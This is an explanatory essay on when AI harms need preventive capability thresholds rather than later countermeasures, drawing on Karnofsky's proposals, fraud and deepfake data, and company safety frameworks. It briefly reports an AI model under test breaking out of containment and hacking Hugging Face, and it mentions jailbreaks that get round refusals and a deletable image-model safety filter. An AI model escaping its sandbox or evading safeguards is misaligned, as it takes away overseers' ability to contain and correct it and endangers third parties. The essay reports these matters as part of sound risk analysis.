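# AI harms that can be countered after they begin, and harms that must be prevented

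## The argument in outline

Several companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which list the model abilities the company would treat as dangerous and the protections it would then apply. The strictest provisions cover only a few risks, chiefly chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI systems. Most other harms are handled by ordinary means, such as usage rules, the police and the defences of whoever is under attack. One argument for drawing the line there is based on whether society has a chance to respond before most of the damage has happened.

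If a new model is very good at deceiving people, criminals might use it to defraud thousands of bank customers. Each theft would be small compared with the total, and the first thefts would give banks a reason to spend more on detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI. But if a model can guide an untrained person through making and releasing a dangerous pathogen, a single release could cost trillions of dollars, and no smaller pandemics would come first to prompt a defence. On this argument, only the pandemic calls for a capability threshold, which is a level of AI ability at which specified protections must be in place before the developer releases the model or develops it further.

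In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) used the fraud case to explain why some worrying abilities do not belong on a list of thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, published the paper and now lists him as a former visiting scholar. He disclosed in the paper that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies with such a framework, and that through her he has financial exposure to both Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI. Readers can check the logic of his argument without trusting him, but these ties are worth bearing in mind when considering the damage estimates behind his list, which are rough figures he worked out with collaborators.

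### If-then commitments

Capability thresholds are used in if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model has capability X, protections Y will be in place, with delay if necessary. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes one in detail. The "if" in his example is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. In 2023, Karnofsky had worked on the early development of such policies with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

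The "then" sets two conditions. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from extracting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model until it can, which in practice probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

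Such a promise is appealing partly because people can agree to it while disagreeing about when, or whether, the capability will arrive. People who think it will arrive soon can expect protections soon, while those who think it never will have agreed to little more than regular testing.

A capability threshold specifies what a model can do, which is only part of what makes it dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes such thresholds as the approach that frontier safety frameworks most commonly adopt, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the practical reason: evaluators can measure capability more easily than risk, though it is an imperfect proxy. For example, Karnofsky noted that tight enough restrictions on DNA synthesis and other key inputs could make a biological weapon infeasible even for someone with expert advice.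 A threshold based only on capability therefore rests on an unstated assumption about how good the world's other defences are.

Even the capability is hard to observe directly, because nobody can run an experiment in which novices try to make and release a real pathogen. Evaluators use substitutes, such as laboratory work on a harmless organism that presents similar difficulties, or exam questions in biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but passing one doesn't show that it is close. Karnofsky therefore proposed pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. Once a model passes that test, its developer has no practical way to show that the capability is absent, and he argued that the developer should act as though the model may well have it.

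### What the protections cost

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get round the refusals. When Karnofsky wrote in 2024, nobody knew how to make refusal reliable without making the model refuse nearly everything, and there was no guarantee of a solution by any given date. A developer could instead remove hazardous material from the training data, but finding all of it is difficult, and the loss might weaken the model at ordinary chemistry and biology. The developer also has to finish the removal before training starts, because correcting an omission means paying for another training run.

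Training a model to refuse does little good if someone steals the weights, because whoever holds them can undo that training. Protecting the weights takes many separate security practices, and a weakness in one can undermine the others. Karnofsky thought a developer could make theft harder but probably couldn't keep out foreign intelligence services altogether. The same reasoning counts against publishing the weights of a model past the threshold, although publishing weights also has large benefits, including independent research on AI risks.

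Delay is the bluntest of these protections because it withholds the model from everyone, including the great majority who would have used it harmlessly. It may also let a less careful competitor take the lead. Karnofsky accepted that early voluntary commitments might need an escape clause for that situation, letting a developer stop complying if a rival outside the arrangement came close to building something more capable.

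Because of these drawbacks, Karnofsky reserved thresholds for threats that only difficult protections can reduce to a low level. He saw no need for an elaborate promise where a quick, easy measure would remove the risk, because the developer can take that measure as soon as the risk looks even somewhat plausible.

### Three moments at which protection can begin

Protection can begin before any model has the dangerous capability. Strong security for model weights takes long preparation, so a developer that wants it in time has to act on a forecast, and may spend heavily to guard against a capability that never appears. Developers can improve the forecast by looking for lesser capabilities that tend to appear first. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) takes a similar approach, using "precursory capabilities" to make existing thresholds easier to apply.

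Efforts to reduce harm can also start later, after someone has observed the capability in a model but before anyone has come to harm. Other institutions can then join in. Banks can improve fraud detection, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can check their customers more carefully. Such steps are called countermeasures because they reduce harm and begin after people have seen either a dangerous capability or harm from it.

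The last starting point is after harm has occurred, when there are victims and a known method of attack.

Which threats deserve a threshold depends on when countermeasures are assumed to start. Karnofsky required a threat's damage potential to stay high despite countermeasures begun once people have observed AI models with the capability. Damage potential is the harm a threat could do after allowing for the countermeasures society would probably take. This test is stricter than one that counts only countermeasures begun after the first harm. Suppose testers find a dangerous ability in January, criminals first use it in July, and an effective defence takes five months to build. Those five months are the response lag, the time between deciding to respond and having a countermeasure that works at scale. If defenders wait for the first attacks, the damage runs from July to December. If they start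 in January, the defence is ready in June and the attacks largely fail. A test that counted only responses to harm might therefore give this threat a threshold, while Karnofsky's would not.

In his fraud example, "early incidents" prompt the banks to invest, so the response begins only after some customers have lost money. He still expected it to greatly reduce the potential for fraud before the damage became too large. If he is right, fraud doesn't qualify even when the response starts late. The rule makes a difference for threats that society could contain with a few months' notice but not without it.

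It is doubtful that society will get those months. The people who first observe a capability usually work for the company that built the model, and a bank cannot prepare for something it has not heard about. The company may also release the model soon after testing it, which leaves little time between the observation and the first misuse. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, wrote that policymakers face a difficulty because many potential risks have not emerged yet but could emerge quickly. The faster they emerge, the less his stricter rule differs in practice from waiting for harm.

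### The damage criterion

How large must the remaining damage be? Karnofsky looked for threats that meet at least one of two conditions:

- a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe with total damages to society of more than $100 billion;
- a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe with total damages of more than $10 billion.

The two conditions accept a lower probability when the potential damage is larger. If "nontrivial" meant 1 percent and "substantial" meant 10 percent, each would correspond to an expected loss of at least $1 billion. These percentages are illustrative, and the expected loss changes in proportion to them. He wrote that, in principle, the protections should reduce expected damages by more than their cost, including the benefits lost by delaying or restricting AI. The dollar figures are a rough way to identify threats for which protections might meet that test.

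He proposed six candidates to provoke discussion: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyber operations, one for persuasion and one for the automation of AI research. He did not include fraud. He thought the case for very high damages was probably weaker for the cyber candidates than for some of the others.

The criterion specifies how much damage must remain after countermeasures. It does not explicitly require most of that damage to come from one or a few incidents. The word "catastrophe" suggests such a requirement, since a year of separate thefts adding up to $20 billion is not obviously one catastrophe. But when Karnofsky applied the criterion to software vulnerabilities, he counted damage per year, which could be the sum of many attacks. The concentration of damage in a few incidents is relevant as an explanation of why countermeasures would fail.

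Karnofsky came closer to a direct statement in the earlier paper on if-then commitments, where he wrote that risks which "build up over many relatively smaller incidents" may suit noticing and reacting better than commitments made in advance. His reason, however, was that such risks may be too hard to anticipate or prepare for, whereas the point of the fraud example is that the banks' response would probably work. A harm might build up through thousands of small incidents that nobody foresaw and that nobody can reverse afterwards. Advance commitments would then be hard to write, and reacting would not help much either.

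### The argument in numbered premises

With dispersed damage meaning damage that is the sum of many incidents, each small beside the total, the argument runs as follows.

1. Strict controls are costly, so they should go to threats that cheaper measures cannot contain.
2. Dispersed damage gives society time to respond before the total is large.
3. Concentrated damage does not.
4. So threats of concentrated damage need preventive controls, protections in place before a model with the dangerous capability becomes available.

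The first premise combines an empirical claim with a judgement about priorities. The claim is that strict controls are burdensome. Better technology could change that: if reliable refusal became easy to achieve, developers would have little reason to ration it and could apply it to fraud as well. The judgement is that developers should use burdensome controls where no lighter measure works. Most people would probably accept this, although they may disagree about how much risk to tolerate before imposing such controls.

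The claim about dispersed damage is empirical, and it requires more than time to respond. Somebody has to use that time, and the response has to work. Banks bear some of the losses from fraud and can measure them, so they have a reason to respond and information to guide the response. Where the victims are scattered and nobody keeps count, the same amount of time might pass with no response.

The claim that concentrated damage leaves no time is also empirical, and it is too strong as worded. A pandemic may leave little time between the first harm and most of the harm, but testers could have seen the relevant capability in a model long before anyone misused it. Under Karnofsky's rule, countermeasures that begin at that point count. The argument therefore needs the further premise that the time between observing the capability and its first serious misuse is shorter than the response lag. For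 a biological weapon, this depends partly on how quickly suppliers could tighten control of DNA synthesis, and the answer could differ between countries or decades.

The conclusion also depends on prevention being possible. Karnofsky confined if-then commitments mainly to domains where prevention is a feasible and important part of managing the risk. If another developer is about to publish the weights of an equally capable model, one company's controls do little more than gain some time. The harm must also be large, which the dollar criterion requires. A single factory fire does concentrated damage, but nobody proposes a capability threshold for it. The argument gives a reason to control some threats in advance, but it does not rule out doing the same for dispersed harms, since one with a long enough response lag could also meet the criterion.

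Evidence for the empirical premises was thin when Karnofsky set out his criterion. Statistics on past catastrophes do not straightforwardly give the likelihood of harms from technology that does not exist yet, and he reported that threat modelling, the work of tracing how a capability could lead to damage, had not produced an in-depth public report for any of his candidates. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that, more basically, analysts cannot yet list the large-scale harms to which they would attach probabilities. Analysts also tend to infer future risks only from past experience, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem. If so, a list of thresholds could omit a serious threat because nobody has thought of it, even if its compilers carefully estimate the damage from the threats they include. Carpenter and colleagues propose generating catastrophic scenarios systematically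 and then estimating the likelihood and cost of each, much as an insurance underwriter would.

Some of the evidence can be gathered before a dangerous model exists. Karnofsky suggested an experiment in which novices attempt safe laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of making a weapon, some of them with advice from a human expert who stands in for a future AI. If the advice hardly improves their results, a model that only equals the expert should add little danger. A large improvement would give a first measure of how much danger such a model could add.

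## Concentrated and dispersed damage: what is lost before a response works

Before a response to a new harm can work, people have to notice the harm, find its cause, design a remedy, deploy it and get it to most of those at risk. Damage keeps accumulating until the last step is done, so two harms of the same average size can cause very different losses before then.

Payment scams show how a response can be delayed. Victims of romance scams make about ten payments on average before they realise they have been deceived, according to bank figures in LBC's *APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated £73m per year* (2026). Attributing harm to AI is also slow. The FBI has published its internet crime report for 25 years, but the edition covering 2025 was the first with a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. A remedy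 may also miss many of the people who need it. British rules that require banks to refund scam victims apply only to personal, micro-business and charity accounts, and to claims of up to £85,000.

Some of the work of responding to a harm can begin before anyone is harmed. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, describe a "misuse chain" that runs from the capabilities an attacker needs, through the misuse and the harm, to the response. They point out that a measure early in the chain can make later steps easier. For example, if a developer can trace a piece of text back to the user who generated it, the police can find the culprit sooner. The developer might make its model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that software can detect and readers can't, though a second model could remove the pattern by paraphrasing. Keeping a database of everything the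 model writes would also work, but it would reduce privacy and occasionally produce false matches.

### A simple model of the loss

The model below is an illustration. Its numbers are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and they do not come from any study. Let *D* be the average damage per year, *d* the damage per incident, *k* the number of incidents before anyone decides to respond, and *L* the response lag in years. Then:

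expected loss before the remedy works = *kd* + *DL*

The first term is the cost of the incidents needed for people to notice the harm, attribute it and decide to act. The second is the cost of the damage that continues while they design, deploy and spread the remedy. If *D* is $10 billion a year and *L* is half a year, the second term is $5 billion, whether the damage is dispersed or concentrated.

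In the dispersed case each incident costs $10,000, so there are a million incidents a year. If 1,000 of them prompt a response, the first term is only $10 million and the total is about $5 billion. At that rate, 1,000 incidents would take about nine hours, which is unrealistically fast for noticing a crime wave. But the result doesn't depend on such speed, because the first term would still be only $1 billion if it took 100,000 incidents, or about five weeks, to prompt a response.

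Damage is concentrated when most of it comes from one or a few incidents. Here a single incident costs $1 trillion, so an average of $10 billion a year means one incident per century. If the first incident prompts the response, *k* is 1 and the first term is $1 trillion. The response lag adds only $5 billion.

A loss of $1 trillion is about 200 times a loss of $5 billion, but it arrives after an average wait of 100 years and may not arrive in anyone's lifetime. A fairer comparison gives both cases the same 20 years and asks how much damage a policy would avert. Assume that incidents follow a Poisson process, which means that they arrive at random at a constant average rate and that one incident makes the next neither more nor less likely. With no policy at all, the expected damage over 20 years is $200 billion in both cases. Now compare two policies:

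- a remedy that cuts damage by 90 percent once it is in place, with work on it starting after the *k*th incident and taking half a year;
- a preventive control that cuts damage by 50 percent from the first day.

The control averts half of $200 billion, or $100 billion, in both cases.

In the dispersed case, the remedy is ready after just over half a year and then works for the remaining 19.5 years. It averts 0.9 × $10 billion × 19.5, or about $175 billion in damage.

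In the concentrated case nobody starts on the remedy until a catastrophe has happened. The chance of getting through 20 years without one is e^(−0.2), or about 82 percent, and in all those histories the remedy never exists. If the first catastrophe comes after *T* years, the remedy works for the remaining 19.5 − *T* years, or not at all if *T* is more than 19.5. Averaged over every possible *T*, the time for which the remedy works is:

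19.5 − 100 × (1 − e^(−0.195)) ≈ 1.8 years

So the remedy averts 0.9 × $10 billion × 1.8, or about $16 billion.

| Over 20 years | Dispersed damage | Concentrated damage |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage with no policy | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Averted by the remedy | about $175 billion | about $16 billion |
| Averted by the preventive control | $100 billion | $100 billion |

The remedy is the better policy for dispersed damage but much the worse one for concentrated damage, even though the average damage per year is the same. This reversal is mostly due to the wait for the first catastrophe. The response lag contributes very little, since a remedy that people could build instantly would avert $17 billion in the concentrated case instead of $16 billion.

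The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that work starts only after harm. Under Karnofsky's rule, which also counts countermeasures begun when testers first see the capability, the remedy could be ready after half a year and would avert about $175 billion in each case. The argument for the control then depends on whether defenders can build an effective remedy before they have seen an attack, and whether anyone would pay for it.

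The assumed strength of the control matters less when damage is concentrated. The control would then do better than the remedy if it cut damage by more than 8 percent, compared with almost 88 percent when damage is dispersed. The length of the period matters too, but for concentrated damage the remedy would do better only if the period were extended from 20 years to nearly two centuries.

The model favours the control because it leaves out the control's cost, which society pays every year, including in the 82 percent of histories where no catastrophe would have occurred anyway. It also assumes that the control works from the first day. However, the model understates the control's benefit by counting all damage in dollars, which leaves out irreversible harm.

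Delay can reverse the result for dispersed damage as well. The remedy averts $9 billion for each year it is in place, so it must be in place for about 11 of the 20 years to match the control's $100 billion. If it takes more than about nine years to arrive, the control averts more damage. This threshold is the same whether society spends those years building the remedy or failing to decide on one.

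### Fraud, where banks bear some of the loss

Karnofsky expected early thefts to push banks to improve their fraud detection before the damage grew too large. Britain offers a partial test of this because its law treats two kinds of payment fraud differently. In unauthorised fraud, a criminal uses stolen card details or breaks into an account. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the criminal tricks the victim into sending the money.

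The law protects victims of unauthorised fraud, and banks fully refund them in more than 98 percent of cases, according to Take Five's *Over £600 million stolen by fraudsters in first half of 2025* (2025). Banks therefore save money whenever they stop this kind of fraud. They stopped £1.68 billion of it in 2025, according to UK Finance (2026), the trade body for British banks. Unauthorised losses fell by 5 percent that year to £703.4 million, while losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud rose by 19 percent to £576.4 million, according to LBC's *£576.4m lost to authorised push payment scams in 2025* (2026). In the first half of 2026, unauthorised losses fell by another 2 percent, to £343.5 million, and APP losses rose by 22 percent, to £316 million, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance* (2026).

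Banks may defend best against the losses they have to cover, which would explain this pattern. APP fraud could also be harder to detect, because the bank sees a genuine customer making a payment on purpose. The two trends are also connected, because better authentication and detection are pushing criminals towards scams in which victims make the payment themselves, according to UK Finance. A countermeasure can succeed against one method while total losses still rise. Total payment fraud in Britain rose by 4 percent in 2025 and by 8 percent in the first half of 2026.

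A change in the law gives better evidence about incentives, because it altered who pays for the same kind of fraud. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most victims of APP fraud within the scope of the rules, unless the customer was grossly negligent. The Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rules, commissioned Frontier Economics to review them. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the refund requirement was a significant reason banks acted against APP fraud, although not the only one. It put the effect at about 21 percent of APP losses sent over Faster Payments, Britain's system for quick bank transfers, or £73 million a year.

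UK Finance replied that refunds were "not stopping fraud" and pointed to the 19 percent rise in its own figures. The PSR explained that the two sets of data differ partly because Frontier Economics dated each scam by when the payment was made, while UK Finance used the date the bank closed the claim. Counting by payment date misses recent scams that victims haven't noticed yet, a serious problem with romance and investment fraud, while counting by closing date includes some scams that happened before the rules began. Both sides also have a stake in the answer, since the regulator was having its own policy assessed and the banks want technology and telecoms companies to share the cost. The further rise in 2026 is hard to attribute to old claims alone, though losses might have been higher without the rules.

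The banks have a point that online platforms are missing from the response. In the first half of 2026, 58 percent of APP cases began online, but banks refund the victims. Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta lets suspicious advertisers collect up to 32 automated "strikes" for financial fraud before it bans them. If that is accurate, Meta has much less reason than a bank to stop scams, though it is well placed to stop many of them early.

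American losses are far larger. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $20.877 billion in losses for 2025, up 26 percent from 2024, including $17.7 billion from fraud, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Consumers separately reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses to the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, up from just over $12 billion in 2024. Some losses may appear in both totals, because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies. The true figure is probably much higher than either. The FTC estimated that fraud could have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, including unreported losses, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

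Not all of these losses involved AI. Losses in FBI complaints that mentioned AI came to $893 million in 2025, about 4 percent of the total. The bureau said the true figure could be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims may well not know that software wrote the messages or cloned the voice. Karnofsky's prediction was about the extra fraud that AI makes possible, and nobody has measured that well enough to say whether he was right. The figures do count against a more optimistic version of his argument, in which having time to respond is enough to keep total losses small. Reported losses to imposter scams, in which the criminal poses as a bank, a business or an official, have nearly tripled since 2020, according to the FTC (2026). Banks and governments have known about these scams throughout that time.

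### Intimate images, where victims bear the cost

When bank customers lose money to fraud, their banks lose money too. By contrast, AI tools that generate sexual images of real people without their consent mostly harm the person in the image, who usually has no power over the tool or the sites that spread its output. This harm is dispersed in the same sense as the harm from fraud, because each image is a separate incident.

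These tools became popular from 2017, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Some responses came within about five years. In the couple of years before Anderljung and Hazell wrote in 2023, several jurisdictions introduced laws or voluntary frameworks on such images. OpenAI also filtered sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2, and the makers of Stable Diffusion, a model anyone could download, did something similar for version 2.0. But users could switch off the safety filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code.

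People have since downloaded pornographic deepfake apps hundreds of millions of times, and Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, helped create millions of sexual images without consent, including images of minors. Outrage over Grok led to an EU-wide ban, which legislators approved in May 2026 and which took effect on December 2, 2026. The ban prohibits selling or using AI systems that generate such images or child sexual abuse material, and it requires providers of more general systems to build in adequate safeguards. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

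The ban therefore took effect about nine years after the tools became popular. In the illustrative model, a preventive control starts to do better than a later remedy at roughly that delay, even for dispersed damage. The comparison is loose because no one has a credible dollar figure for this harm and the 90 percent remedy is hypothetical. Still, it shows that the number of people harmed per incident is a poor guide to whether a later response will be good enough.

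European politicians drew a similar conclusion. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that taking images down after the harm is done is far from enough, as *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* reported. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the members of the European Parliament behind the ban, said he chose to target the technology instead of reprimanding platforms. For new AI systems, the ban works much like the preventive controls that company frameworks reserve for catastrophic risks, because safeguards must be in place before a system reaches the market.

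The last step, reaching most of the people at risk, had barely begun when the ban took effect. On its first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act. Legal commentators cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) are concerned that some national authorities may also lack the legal powers to enforce the ban. Sites hosted outside the EU will be even harder to reach.

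The second premise of the argument, that dispersed damage gives society time to respond before the total is large, therefore needs a qualification, because society doesn't always use that time. It had years to respond to both fraud and intimate images. Banks used some of that time to counter fraud because they were losing money. The companies best placed to act on intimate images had less reason to, and much of the time passed without an effective remedy. Whether dispersed harm is countered seems to depend at least as much on the incentives of whoever controls the remedy as on the size of each incident.

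### When a near miss comes first

The third premise, that concentrated damage leaves no time to respond, does not account for near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did little or none. For example, police might arrest someone who had tried to make a pathogen and failed. That arrest could prompt the same response as a real attack, with almost no harm done.

In the model, if a harmless warning starts work on the remedy, the first term, *kd*, falls from $1 trillion to zero. The expected loss before the remedy works is then $5 billion, the same as in the dispersed case. This loss comes from the roughly 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe during the half-year lag.

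How much this helps depends on how often warnings come and how often people act on them. Suppose harmless warnings arrive at random, once every ten years on average, while catastrophes still arrive once a century. If people act on every warning, the remedy averts about $103 billion over 20 years, slightly more than the preventive control. It averts about $72 billion if they act on half of the warnings, and about $30 billion if they act on one in ten. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented.

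*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes conditions for a warning to have an effect. It must come early enough for a response to prevent the larger harm. It should make a strong impression and happen quickly enough that people notice a distinct event instead of getting used to a slow change. It should also be unexpected, since an event that everyone foresaw gives nobody a reason to change their mind. The essay doesn't draw these conditions from a study of past near misses, but the history of intimate images fits the point about suddenness. Years of gradual spread led to scattered laws, and then one conspicuous episode with Grok brought an EU-wide ban.

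Disclosing a near miss can also prompt other companies to look for their own. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* recounts that after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a model under test had broken out and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found three similar incidents. If a company keeps a near miss secret, others don't get that reason to check.

Near misses are also easy to misread. If an attacker fails because of a careless mistake, officials may conclude that existing defences are adequate, when a more careful attacker would have succeeded. The first serious attempt may also succeed, leaving no earlier warning to recognise. Developers can depend less on luck by testing models for dangerous capabilities, because a test that finds one provides a warning without causing harm. By the essay's standards, though, such a warning may be weak, because it has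 no victims and may reach the public only as a few paragraphs in a technical document, if the developer publishes it at all.

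## Speed, irreversibility and harm too large to compensate

The number of incidents only partly determines whether it is safe to wait. Society can respond too late to harm spread across many incidents, as it did with intimate images, and an early warning can leave enough time to avert a single disaster. Company frameworks give more weight to how quickly a harm occurs and whether it can be undone.

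Discussions of AI risk often run together four properties of a harm. Severity is the total amount of harm, however many incidents it takes. Concentration is the share of that total that comes from one or a few incidents. Speed is how soon most of the harm has happened once it begins. Irreversibility is how much of the harm nobody can undo afterwards at a feasible cost. These properties often come apart:

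| Case | Severity | Concentration | Speed | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software outage | Up to billions of dollars | One faulty update | Hours | Low, since technicians can restore the machines |
| Stolen model weights | None at first, then whatever the thieves can do | One theft, perhaps many later misuses | Instant loss of control, harm months later | High, since the owner cannot recall the copies |
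| Loss of a species | Hard to express in money | Many small losses of habitat | Decades | Complete once the last breeding population has gone |
| Pandemic | Up to millions of deaths and trillions of dollars | One origin, millions of infections | Months or years | Deaths are permanent, but people can prevent later ones |

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update reached them within an hour and a half, too fast for anyone to stop it midway, but most of the computers were working again within about a week.

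When someone steals a model's weights, the owner immediately and permanently loses control of them, because the thief can make any number of copies. Any harm from the theft comes later, so defenders may still be able to prevent it by repairing vulnerable software or tightening checks on DNA orders in the meantime.

Only the last step in a species' decline, extinction, is irreversible. Conservationists can often halt the decline until quite late, but each small loss of habitat looks tolerable, and nobody may know which one will be decisive.

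A pandemic is the hardest of these cases to classify. It counts as one incident because every infection descends from a single origin, yet it does its damage over months, and health authorities could in principle interrupt it at many points. But an outbreak that doubles every week is about a thousand times larger after ten weeks, so a response that would have been ample at the start may be hopeless by the time it is ready. Even a fairly slow harm can become too large to counter if it grows quickly compared with the time needed to respond.

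### "Instantaneous or irremediable"

Meta's first framework (2025) includes an explicit rule about speed and irreversibility. Among other criteria, an outcome must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that its effects are "immediately felt, or inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) included an almost identical test and credited Meta's framework with informing its criteria. Meta kept the test in its successor framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

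OpenAI's version may not last. In May 2026, the company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

The word "or" means that a harm needs only one of the two properties. A sudden outage that technicians can repair within a week qualifies, and so does a decades-long decline that nobody can stop, if the harm is severe enough to meet the other criteria.

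Speed alone is a weak reason for prevention. A fast harm can't be stopped midway, but people can still repair the damage, compensate the victims and make the next incident less likely. Whether that is enough depends on severity, meaning how much damage occurs before the repairs are complete. A sudden harm can also be foreseen long in advance. An asteroid would do much of its damage within moments, but astronomers might see it coming decades ahead, in time to deflect it.

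The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Meta and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) combines "velocity and irreversibility" in a single criterion because, it says, such risks typically lack adequate warning signs, so developers may not have time to react. Lack of warning is a better argument for prevention than speed, but it concerns the evidence people have before the harm starts, and developers test their models partly to obtain such evidence.

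Irremediability is a stronger reason for prevention. If no feasible measure can stop or repair a harm once it has begun, only measures taken beforehand can help, however slowly the harm unfolds. The size of the harm still matters, because small harms, such as a broken vase, can also be irremediable.

Irreversible harm is remediable in this sense if someone can still limit the total. Every death on the road is permanent, but governments can respond to the early deaths by requiring seat belts and so prevent many later ones.

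OpenAI relied on this part of the test when it gave AI self-improvement its own category. It called the risk "potentially irremediable" because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could be hard to track and have severe consequences that are hard to predict. Meta's definition of loss of control requires irreversibility, meaning that humans cannot feasibly regain the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down the systems. As with stolen weights, the harm could come long after the event that made it possible. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually result, without trying to list the harms that might follow.

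Read literally, the test fits pandemics poorly, although they best support the argument for prevention. Most of a pandemic's effects are not immediate, and there are feasible measures against them, including isolation and vaccines. Meta notes that its framework may not cover harms that unfold gradually or that people can partly remedy, which describes most pandemics. Yet both companies cover biological weapons. The test fits pandemics only if "lack of feasible measures" means a lack of measures that would prevent most of the damage in time. OpenAI seems to mean something like this when it describes the worst biological threats as having "few available societal safeguards".

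Meta's newer framework lists large-scale fraud among its catastrophic outcomes, although the losses would probably build up one victim at a time and banks can refund many of them. Either Meta expects the losses to grow faster than anyone can respond, or it applies its test for catastrophic outcomes loosely.

Karnofsky's damage potential, the harm that remains after likely countermeasures, is a better test. Speed and irreversibility are two common reasons this harm may be large, but neither is necessarily decisive on its own.

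### The value of waiting

Economists worked out in the 1970s why irreversibility can justify delay. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when the value of preserving it is uncertain. An owner who waits can still build later, but cannot restore the wilderness after building. If the owner will learn more about the land's value over time, waiting has an extra benefit, because the owner can still act on that information. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

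Economists call this benefit quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. It does not depend on a dislike of risk, so even someone who cares only about average outcomes should take it into account.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer has a new model that is safe with probability 0.9. If it is safe, release brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If it is unsafe, release brings no benefit and causes irreversible harm of 150. Waiting one period reveals for certain whether the model is safe.

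- Release now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 3.
- Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

A developer who waits gives up the first period's benefit, but then releases the model only if it is safe, and so never causes the harm. A developer who considered only immediate release and never releasing would release immediately, because the first is worth 3 and the second 0. With waiting as a third option, the developer would choose to wait.

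Now suppose the developer can stop the harm and limit the loss to 10, perhaps by withdrawing the model and paying for repairs. Releasing the model now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17, while waiting is still worth 9. The developer should therefore release it now and stop any harm that occurs.

Irreversibility matters in this example only because it makes the loss large. A repair bill of 150 would affect the decision in the same way as permanent harm of 150. With the other numbers unchanged, immediate release is better than waiting if the loss is below 90. If the loss is above 180, immediate release is worse even than never releasing the model. The option to wait changes the decision only when the loss is between 90 and 180.

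The example also assumes a perfect test. If testers sometimes pass a dangerous model, waiting is worth 9 − 15*m*, where *m* is the chance that they miss the danger. Waiting is then better than immediate release only if they catch more than 60 percent of dangerous models. That could be hard for AI evaluations, which have to use substitutes for the dangerous task.

Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this "independent learning". Some facts about an AI model, however, may emerge only when people use it. If the developer waited and learned nothing, release in the second period would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −6. The developer would then never release the model, so waiting would be worth 0, less than the 3 from releasing it at once. A developer who delays release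 therefore needs a plan for learning something in the meantime. A limited release to trusted users may provide some of the information with less at stake.

Arrow and Fisher were concerned with actions that nobody can take back. Publishing an AI model's weights is such an action, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it. Even then, users may already have used the model to cause harm that the company can't undo.

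### Sunstein's principle and its limit

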